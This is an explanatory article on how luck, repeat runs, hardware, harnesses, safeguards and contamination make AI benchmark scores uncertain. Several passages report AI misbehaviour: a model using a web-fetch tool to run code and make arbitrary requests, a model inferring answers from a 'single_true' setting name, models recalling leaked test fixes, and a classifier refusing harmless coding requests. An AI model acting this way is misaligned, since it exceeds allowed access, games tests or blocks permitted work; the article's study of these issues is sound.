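The top score on a leaderboard is the highest of many, so luck tends to inflate it, an effect known as the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score, which leaves a corrected score of 78.3%.

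They estimated the inflation in the top score with a type of bootstrap. Each round draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranks all the models on them. The winner's score on the drawn tasks is usually higher than the same model's score on all 500. The estimated inflation is the average of this difference over 5,000 rounds, scaled down to allow for the smaller draws. The adjustment applies to whichever model ranks first.

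The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues found that seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Comparing each rise with 0.9 points is a little harsh, because luck had probably inflated the previous record too. A rise of 0.5 points between two inflated records can still reflect a real improvement.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. To check the method, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't prevent this bias, because it comes from chance rather than contamination.

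### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can publish an interval for each model's rank as well as its score. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes a method in which the tester compares a model with every other one and applies Holm's correction. If, among 15 models, two are significantly better than the model and four are significantly worse, its rank interval runs from third to eleventh.

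A model's rank interval depends on what the ranking is meant to generalize to. Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model's interval contained only one rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals widened, and three models' intervals included fourth place.

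They also suggest testing whether a lead exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 points, since a statistically significant gap can be too small for users to notice.

Taking the middle 95% of a model's ranks in an ordinary bootstrap is simpler but unreliable. In simulations where some models were equally good, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*) found that such intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests. This happens because chance differences in the original scores put equal models in an order, and that order partly persists when the scores are resampled. Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks in each round to reduce this effect.

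On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues gave both leaders an interval from first to sixth place and put 13 models in the top tier. The target coverage was 80%, so 95% intervals would probably put more models in that tier.

An interval that is valid for one model chosen in advance may not be valid for the winner. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes intervals for a single model's rank from intervals that must hold for all models at once. With 15 models, the first kind requires 14 comparisons and the second requires 105. Someone who looks at the results and then announces that the top model is truly first needs the second kind. For rankings from human votes, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds the second kind from intervals for the difference between every pair of models.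 If all the difference intervals are correct, all the rank intervals are too.

### How preference leaderboards calculate their scores

Chatbot Arena, the best-known preference leaderboard, has no fixed items. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

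1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%. The software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes and calculates each interval from the estimated variance of the rating. In an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, from the company that runs the site, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124 and a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131.

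The company, now called Arena, also publishes a "rank spread". According to Arena, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the one it would have if every model with an overlapping interval were better. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so this rule tends to give wide spreads. But it does not correct for the number of models.

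### Llama 4 and private variants

In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That version ranked second, or fifth after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the standard Maverick model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it days later, though many models' scores were close together. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences.

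A confidence interval couldn't have revealed this problem, because the 1,417 rating, even if accurate, belonged to a different model from the one Meta released.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard, and that Google had tested 10. Providers could see the variants' scores and didn't have to publish them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest.

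To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

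LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity.

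The overlap doesn't refute the criticism, because a provider that publishes only its best score is exploiting noise. But the noise seems too small to produce a gain of 100 points. The copies' intervals extended about 21 points on each side, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equally good variants would then gain about 22 points on average. That is enough to pass several models, but it would raise the expected share of votes against an equally good model only from 50% to 53%.

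The larger simulated gains depend on the variants having different true ratings. LMArena considers these gains legitimate because the site is helping providers find their best model. That is reasonable if the provider releases the variant it picked. Even then, fresh votes remove only the gain from luck. A variant that wins because voters like its style will keep its lead, though it may not be better at other work.

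LMArena had first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison objected that this missed the main point because the other variants' scores stay hidden. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three.

Arena adopted neither recommendation in its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model received votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. This removes the bias only if the pre-release votes no longer count toward the score. A rating based on 3,000 pre-release votes and 2,000 new ones would keep about 60% of the original bias.

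### Composite indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, so a lab is less able to choose a flattering result. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of the benchmarks, and rates models higher if they do well on the harder ones.

Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for the index. These were the top four models in its data from September 1, 2026, shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra:

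| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The four models are within 1.4 points of each other, and each interval is about 6 points wide. Astra's later lead of 166 to 164 over Claude Fable 5.1 is also small compared with intervals of this width. Epoch AI could test a lead directly by calculating the gap between two models in each of its 500 bootstrap samples.

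Long-term trends are more reliable than the order of the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The faster trend is based on 13 record-holders whose scores span 26 points. Luck may have helped each of them set a record, but if it added about a point to each score, the slope would stay the same.

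The intervals leave out several kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score exactly 150 and 130 and have no intervals, which suggests that Epoch AI uses them to fix the scale. If so, the other intervals describe positions relative to those two models, and a model's interval can be narrow partly because its score is near one of theirs. Each interval also applies to a single model, with no correction for picking the leader from well over 100.

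Resampling existing results also cannot show what would happen with different benchmarks, or correct an error that affects all of a model's scores. For example, The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in another format, the index score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, rose from 36 to 43.

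## How much scores move with seeds, repeat runs and test setups

A model's score on a fixed set of questions can vary for four reasons. The model may sample different answers on each run. Training with a different seed would have produced a slightly different model. The computers that run the test may provide different amounts of memory or time. The harness or prompt may also differ. Averaging repeat runs of the same test reduces only the variation from sampling.

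| Source of variation | A good measurement of its size | Do more runs of the same test reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs on 500 coding tasks | Yes |
| Training seed | None for a flagship model | No |
| Hardware and infrastructure | 6 points between the tightest and loosest resource limits on a command-line test | No |
| Harness or prompt | 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 at the same effort setting | No |

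### Repeat runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran all 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points.

The best and worst of ten runs are usually about three standard deviations apart, so the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points makes a typical run look less reliable than it is. But a launch claim compares two models, and both scores vary. With one run each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point lead has a p-value of about 0.16. These figures apply only to claims about these 500 tasks. Stronger models' scores vary less because fewer tasks pass in some runs and fail in others. At a success rate of 95%, the standard deviation between runs on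 500 tasks can't exceed about 1 point.

The runs varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time. Servers process requests in batches and round their arithmetic slightly differently from batch to batch, which occasionally changes the choice of a word. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so the difference grows. On one task, two runs of the same model at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. The lower temperature also cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% but barely changed another's.

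Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of each model to detect a true 2-point difference with 80% power, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. Five runs of each, Anthropic's usual number, would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

Sampling changes scores more on small tests. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the seed used to sample answers. They describe the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the distance between the best and worst runs, because sampling alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points on a 30-question test. In their results, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 9 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions,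 and usually below 2 on MATH500, which has 500.

Noise that large can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. The developers of three models called Open-RS had reported gains of 10% to 15% from giving a small DeepSeek model extra training. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times on AIME 2024. The original model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of them a significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another model built from the same original, averaged 37.0%, and its gain held up. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

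An agent's average score can be stable across repeat runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding-agent setup five times on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

A buyer choosing an agent for one job can't rely on averaging over hundreds of tasks to reduce the noise between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on the single job of improving a program that predicts late flights. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the spread between the six pairings' averages. When comparisons used three runs of each pairing, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.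 Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### Right once and right every time

Testers can also use repeat runs to measure consistency. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, a model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, which is the relevant figure for someone who can check the work and try again. It solved only 15.5% on all five, which is the relevant figure for someone who lets the agent work unsupervised.

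*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, tests for this difference. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires correct answers to all four variants across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

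Much of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each answer, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of questions also lowers both scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so a random selection of easy questions would probably give higher scores. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

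Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the confidence intervals for the stricter score come from a bootstrap that resamples whole families of prompts, so the effective sample is 136 families rather than 544 prompts.

### Training seeds

Training also depends on a random seed, which typically sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. A different seed would produce a different model with somewhat different scores. Labs train a flagship model only once, so nobody can measure how much its scores would vary between seeds. A second full training run to measure this would cost as much as building another flagship.

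For many launch claims, this gap doesn't matter. GPT-6 Astra is one fixed set of weights, and customers use those weights. Showing that it beats another released model requires enough questions and trials, but not a second training run.

A claim that a new training method produces better models is different, because it covers every model the method could have produced. Suppose scores vary across training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one model per method, the gap between two methods has a standard error of 2.8 points from seed variation alone, and more questions or repeat trials can't shrink it. Training four models with each method would halve it. When a lab credits a new model's gains to a particular change in training but compares only one model from before the change with one from after, readers can't separate the effect of the change from luck.

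Direct evidence about the size of the effect comes from much smaller models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2020 experiment in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues gave one pretrained language model further training in 2,100 separate runs, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results. They also cite 2018 work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in which variation between runs made reported improvements hard to interpret. Frontier models may vary less or more. A lab could estimate the effect by training several small versions of a model, but it would have to assume that the full-size model varies by a similar amount.

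The two kinds of seed are easy to confuse. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the sampling seed, and their comparison includes one or a few finished models for each training method. Their ten runs are good evidence that the three Open-RS models are no better than the model they started from. But repeat tests of finished models cannot establish their broader conclusion that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning are still lacking.

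### Memory, time limits and hardware

A coding agent installs packages and runs programs during the test, so the computer is part of what the test measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks each time. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processor time and killed the task's container (its isolated workspace) as soon as it used more. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher under the loosest setting, which had no limit, than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

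Raising the memory allowance to three times the recommended level only made the test more stable. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was within noise (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory.

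On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The limit can therefore change both models' scores in a comparison and which one scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads below 3 points on agent tests until the testers have documented and matched their setups. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they didn't measure this.

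Hardware can affect scores even in tests that don't involve an agent. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same small models on five computing clusters and saw AIME 2024 scores differ by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of that difference is probably chance. If each score averaged ten runs, as in most of their experiments, sampling alone would typically produce a gap of roughly 3 to 6 points between the highest and lowest of the five scores, even if the choice of cluster had no effect.

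Changes in the test environment can also affect scores. Nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 relied on outside software that changed after the benchmark was built, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Version 2.1 fixed these and other faults, and the score of one pairing, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 12.1%. Infrastructure problems can also prevent tasks from being run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Depending on the 23 missing results, the score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range.

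### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

The largest differences come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with people. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's makers tested the model in two harnesses at six effort settings, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
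|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures of 99.9% and 62.7% are the best scores in each harness and come from different effort settings. At any single setting, the gap is at least 36 points. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, at about $17,000 to $23,000 per result against $26,000 to $50,000. The table has no error bars, and in the standard harness Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. Repeat runs could show whether that result is chance, but sampling noise could not plausibly explain the gap between the harnesses.

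The scores differ because the Provider Adapter lets the model remember more. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the record of a long game instead of cutting off its beginning. Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. With both settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

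Both harnesses serve a sensible purpose. ARC Prize designed the standard one to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to succeed with it. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings of its own products, since those are what customers get. The standard harness can handicap a model trained to rely on remembering its earlier reasoning. But if each lab supplies its own harness, a lead may come from the software rather than the model.

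A comparison across the two harnesses cannot be defended in this way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW had printed it too. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. When both use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run with a harness from Nvidia. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both of its harnesses.

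A harness doesn't help every model equally, so it can change the gap between their scores. In Bjarnason and colleagues' simple harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In a more elaborate harness, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% of the same tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4%, so Devstral-2's lead fell from 32 points to half a point.

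### The same model name with different safeguards

A hosted model can change after its launch while its name stays the same. In June 2026, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reported a score of 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, for the new model on a test of software engineering. Anthropic later withdrew the model and released it again with a new cybersecurity classifier that screens requests. The classifier also flags some harmless coding requests, which the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% for the second release. The lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%, fell from about 20 points to 9.5.

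Mercor doesn't say what the 6.2 points represent. If they are the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval, and the second score is about as uncertain, the 10.7-point fall has a p-value of about 0.02 even without pairing the results by task. The pattern of the losses is better evidence that the classifier was responsible. The score fell from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve diagnosing faults, but only from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that involve building and connecting systems. A separate test of office and legal work hardly changed, at 43.6% before and 43.3% after. Mercor's June page had listed the original model at 45.0% on that test, so its reported score for that model changed by 1.4 points, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two releases.

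The way a tester treats refusals can matter even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the testing company Vals AI for the first release of Fable 5 on the science test GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The first score measures the two models working together and the second measures what a customer gets from Fable 5 alone, but neither measures what Fable 5 could do without the classifier.

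### Where labs and outside testers agree

Despite the many ways scores can differ, Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond agreed with its own. It compared scores for one model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Six published scores were higher than Epoch AI's and two were lower, with an average difference of 0.7 points in the developers' favour.

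The check could have missed modest exaggeration because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Errors that large probably come mainly from the choice of questions, which was the same for both testers. A standard error based on repeat runs of the same questions would have made smaller gaps detectable. Still, the result is good evidence against large overstatement on this benchmark.

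The finding for multiple-choice questions doesn't carry over to agents, because the test setup affects agents' scores much more. Even without agents, the choice of testing program can matter a little. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models on AIME 2024 in two testing programs. One model scored 26.6% in both. The other scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, a difference of about four answers out of 90 (30 questions, each run three times).

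### What makes a score repeatable, and what repeats cost

For another team to repeat a score on an agent test, the lab would have to publish:

- the model version, the date of the test, and the safeguards that were active
- the number of refusals and how the tester scored them
- the effort setting, temperature and output limit
- the harness and its version, the prompt, and what the model could remember between steps
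- the benchmark version and any tasks left out
- the time limit, the guaranteed memory and processor time, and the level at which the system stops a task
- the number of runs and the spread between them

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed resources and the level at which a task is stopped separately, because a single number leaves no room for a brief spike in memory use. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which allows eight hours per task, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. Testers can see from the version number which old results still count. If the first number changes, they must rerun the test. If the second changes, they need only regrade the existing answers, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid.

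Repeat runs can be cheap or very expensive. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the flight-delay job cost $0.08 per run in one harness and $1.86 in another with the same model. The difference arose mostly because the first harness could reuse stored input. At the higher price, 52 runs would cost about $97. By contrast, the 12 results in ARC Prize's table cost about $359,000 in total, and ten runs at maximum effort in the standard harness would cost about $261,000. Claude Sonnet 5's leaderboard entry on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 21.6 billion tokens, nearly as many as Bjarnason and colleagues used for all 120 of their runs on SWE-bench Verified.

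At that price, most outside testers cannot afford to repeat a test nine or 36 times for each model. Labs that already run several trials per task, as Anthropic does with five to 15, could publish how much scores vary between those trials without new runs.

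## Contaminated and faulty test questions

Confidence intervals, paired tests and repeat runs assume that the benchmark's questions are new to the model and that the answers are marked correctly. If the model learned the answers in training, or the answer key is wrong, the score is off by a similar amount in every run.

### How test questions reach a model

Contamination happens most directly through the training data. Benchmark makers often take questions from public sources or post them online, where the programs that collect training text can find them. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where a test question appears word for word, from copies with superficial changes such as a paraphrase. Translated copies are even harder to detect.

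A training example can also give away the answer to a test question without containing the question's text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such examples semantic duplicates. One exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a training example containing a differently written function that does the same thing.

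A model with web access can look up answers during the test, and blocking the obvious pages may not prevent this. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model allowed to fetch any web address could use outside services to run its own code and make arbitrary web requests. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic now limits the model's fetch tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results.

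Clues in the test environment can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to identify which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a setting whose name included "single_true", and OpenAI retired the test partly for that reason.

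Finally, running a private test on a lab's servers means sending the lab the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize refused to test Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's data-retention rule. The refusal was a precaution against exposing its questions in this way.

### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

Suppose a model can solve 70% of the kind of task that a 500-item benchmark represents. The answers to 100 of the items have leaked, and the model gets all of those right. Its expected score is

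0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 80%, which excludes the true rate of 70%. As with faulty marking, adding items would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The interval is correct for the model's success rate on a pool of tasks where a fifth of the answers have leaked, but that isn't the rate buyers want to know. A paired comparison with an equally able model that hadn't seen the answers would probably show a statistically significant lead for the contaminated model.

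When test questions have leaked into a model's training data, repeat runs can make its score look more trustworthy than it is. The model gets the leaked questions right every time, which reduces the variation between runs. Even if nobody knows how many questions leaked, econometric methods can bound the model's true accuracy.

### Graders that reject valid solutions

Wrong answer keys and overly strict graders cap scores. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and a model can only score higher by reproducing the errors.

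Faulty marking can also favour one model over another. The coding benchmark DeepSWE uses 113 new tasks to avoid contamination, but its hidden tests often fit only one reference solution. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Fable 5.1's failures, it found valid solutions that failed because the model had done more than the task required, such as checking inputs for errors. A model that writes less cautious code would lose fewer points. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, below the 69.9% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5, and the strict tests may explain some of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were affected.

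Labs sometimes replace a faulty grader. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find 183 known vulnerabilities in browser software. OpenAI found that the public grader couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. This limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI told the benchmark's maintainer and added an AI agent to check which flaw was triggered. Scores from the two graders aren't comparable.

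AI graders also have faults. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic cites the makers' finding that the choice of AI judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the models' ranking. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits had targeted the intended flaw.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older coding benchmark. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Its scores became standard in model release tables. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

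The first was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the task description didn't state. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out.

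If nobody could fairly solve any of the 82 questions, the highest fair score on the benchmark would be 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise in the top score. OpenAI doesn't attribute all 31 solutions to memory. But so many of the remaining tasks depend on unstated details that having seen the original fix is one of the few ways left to gain points.

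The evidence supports the view that the benchmark can no longer rank the leading models, because they are within a few points of the cap. OpenAI's broader conclusion, that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability, has only partial support. The audit covered tasks that were hard for o3, so it shows little about the other 362, and Claude Mythos Preview still showed gains after Anthropic removed problems the model might have memorized.

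OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too weak to reject incomplete fixes, which raises scores. The earlier audit was unlikely to find this fault because it examined only tasks that a model tended to fail.

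The top score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The lower count of broken tasks leaves 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memory of the original fix could all have contributed, but the pass rate doesn't show how much each did.

### What detection methods can show

Each of the main methods for detecting contamination gives stronger evidence when it finds something than when it doesn't.

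| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the test's text | The question was in the data | Paraphrases, translations and semantic duplicates |
| Prompt the model to recite the test | The model has seen the text | Learning the solution without memorizing the wording |
| Rewrite the questions | The original wording helped, if the new versions are equally hard | Memory of the solution itself |
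| Compare items from before and after the training cutoff | The model does worse on newer items, for whatever reason | Contamination from older material in a different form |

**Text overlap.** Only someone with access to a model's training data can search it for test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and searched 1% of the data from its first training stage and all of the data from later stages. They found at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in this data, although Olmo's developers had filtered it. The developers have since fixed the error.

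The researchers also found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. They then tried filters that AI developers have described in their publications. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

To measure how duplicate questions affect scores, researchers trained Olmo 3 on artificial duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate estimated from the real data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't rise, so the researchers concluded that the model had become better at MuSR rather than at reasoning.

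That conclusion is less certain than the rise. On the related benchmark for MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so the test may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's real data, so the experiment doesn't show that any published MuSR score is inflated. Their definition of a duplicate is also broad, since some people would say that a model that learns to flatten a list from a different example is learning to program.

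Outsiders can test whether a model has memorized a benchmark's wording. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of the original fix or task description for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of one task from its ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so another AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, so readers can't estimate how many points memorization added to any score.

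Other tests look for text that a model rates as unusually probable. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* cites evidence that these signals are much less informative at the scale of a full training run. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) raises further doubts about detecting contamination in models that reason before answering.

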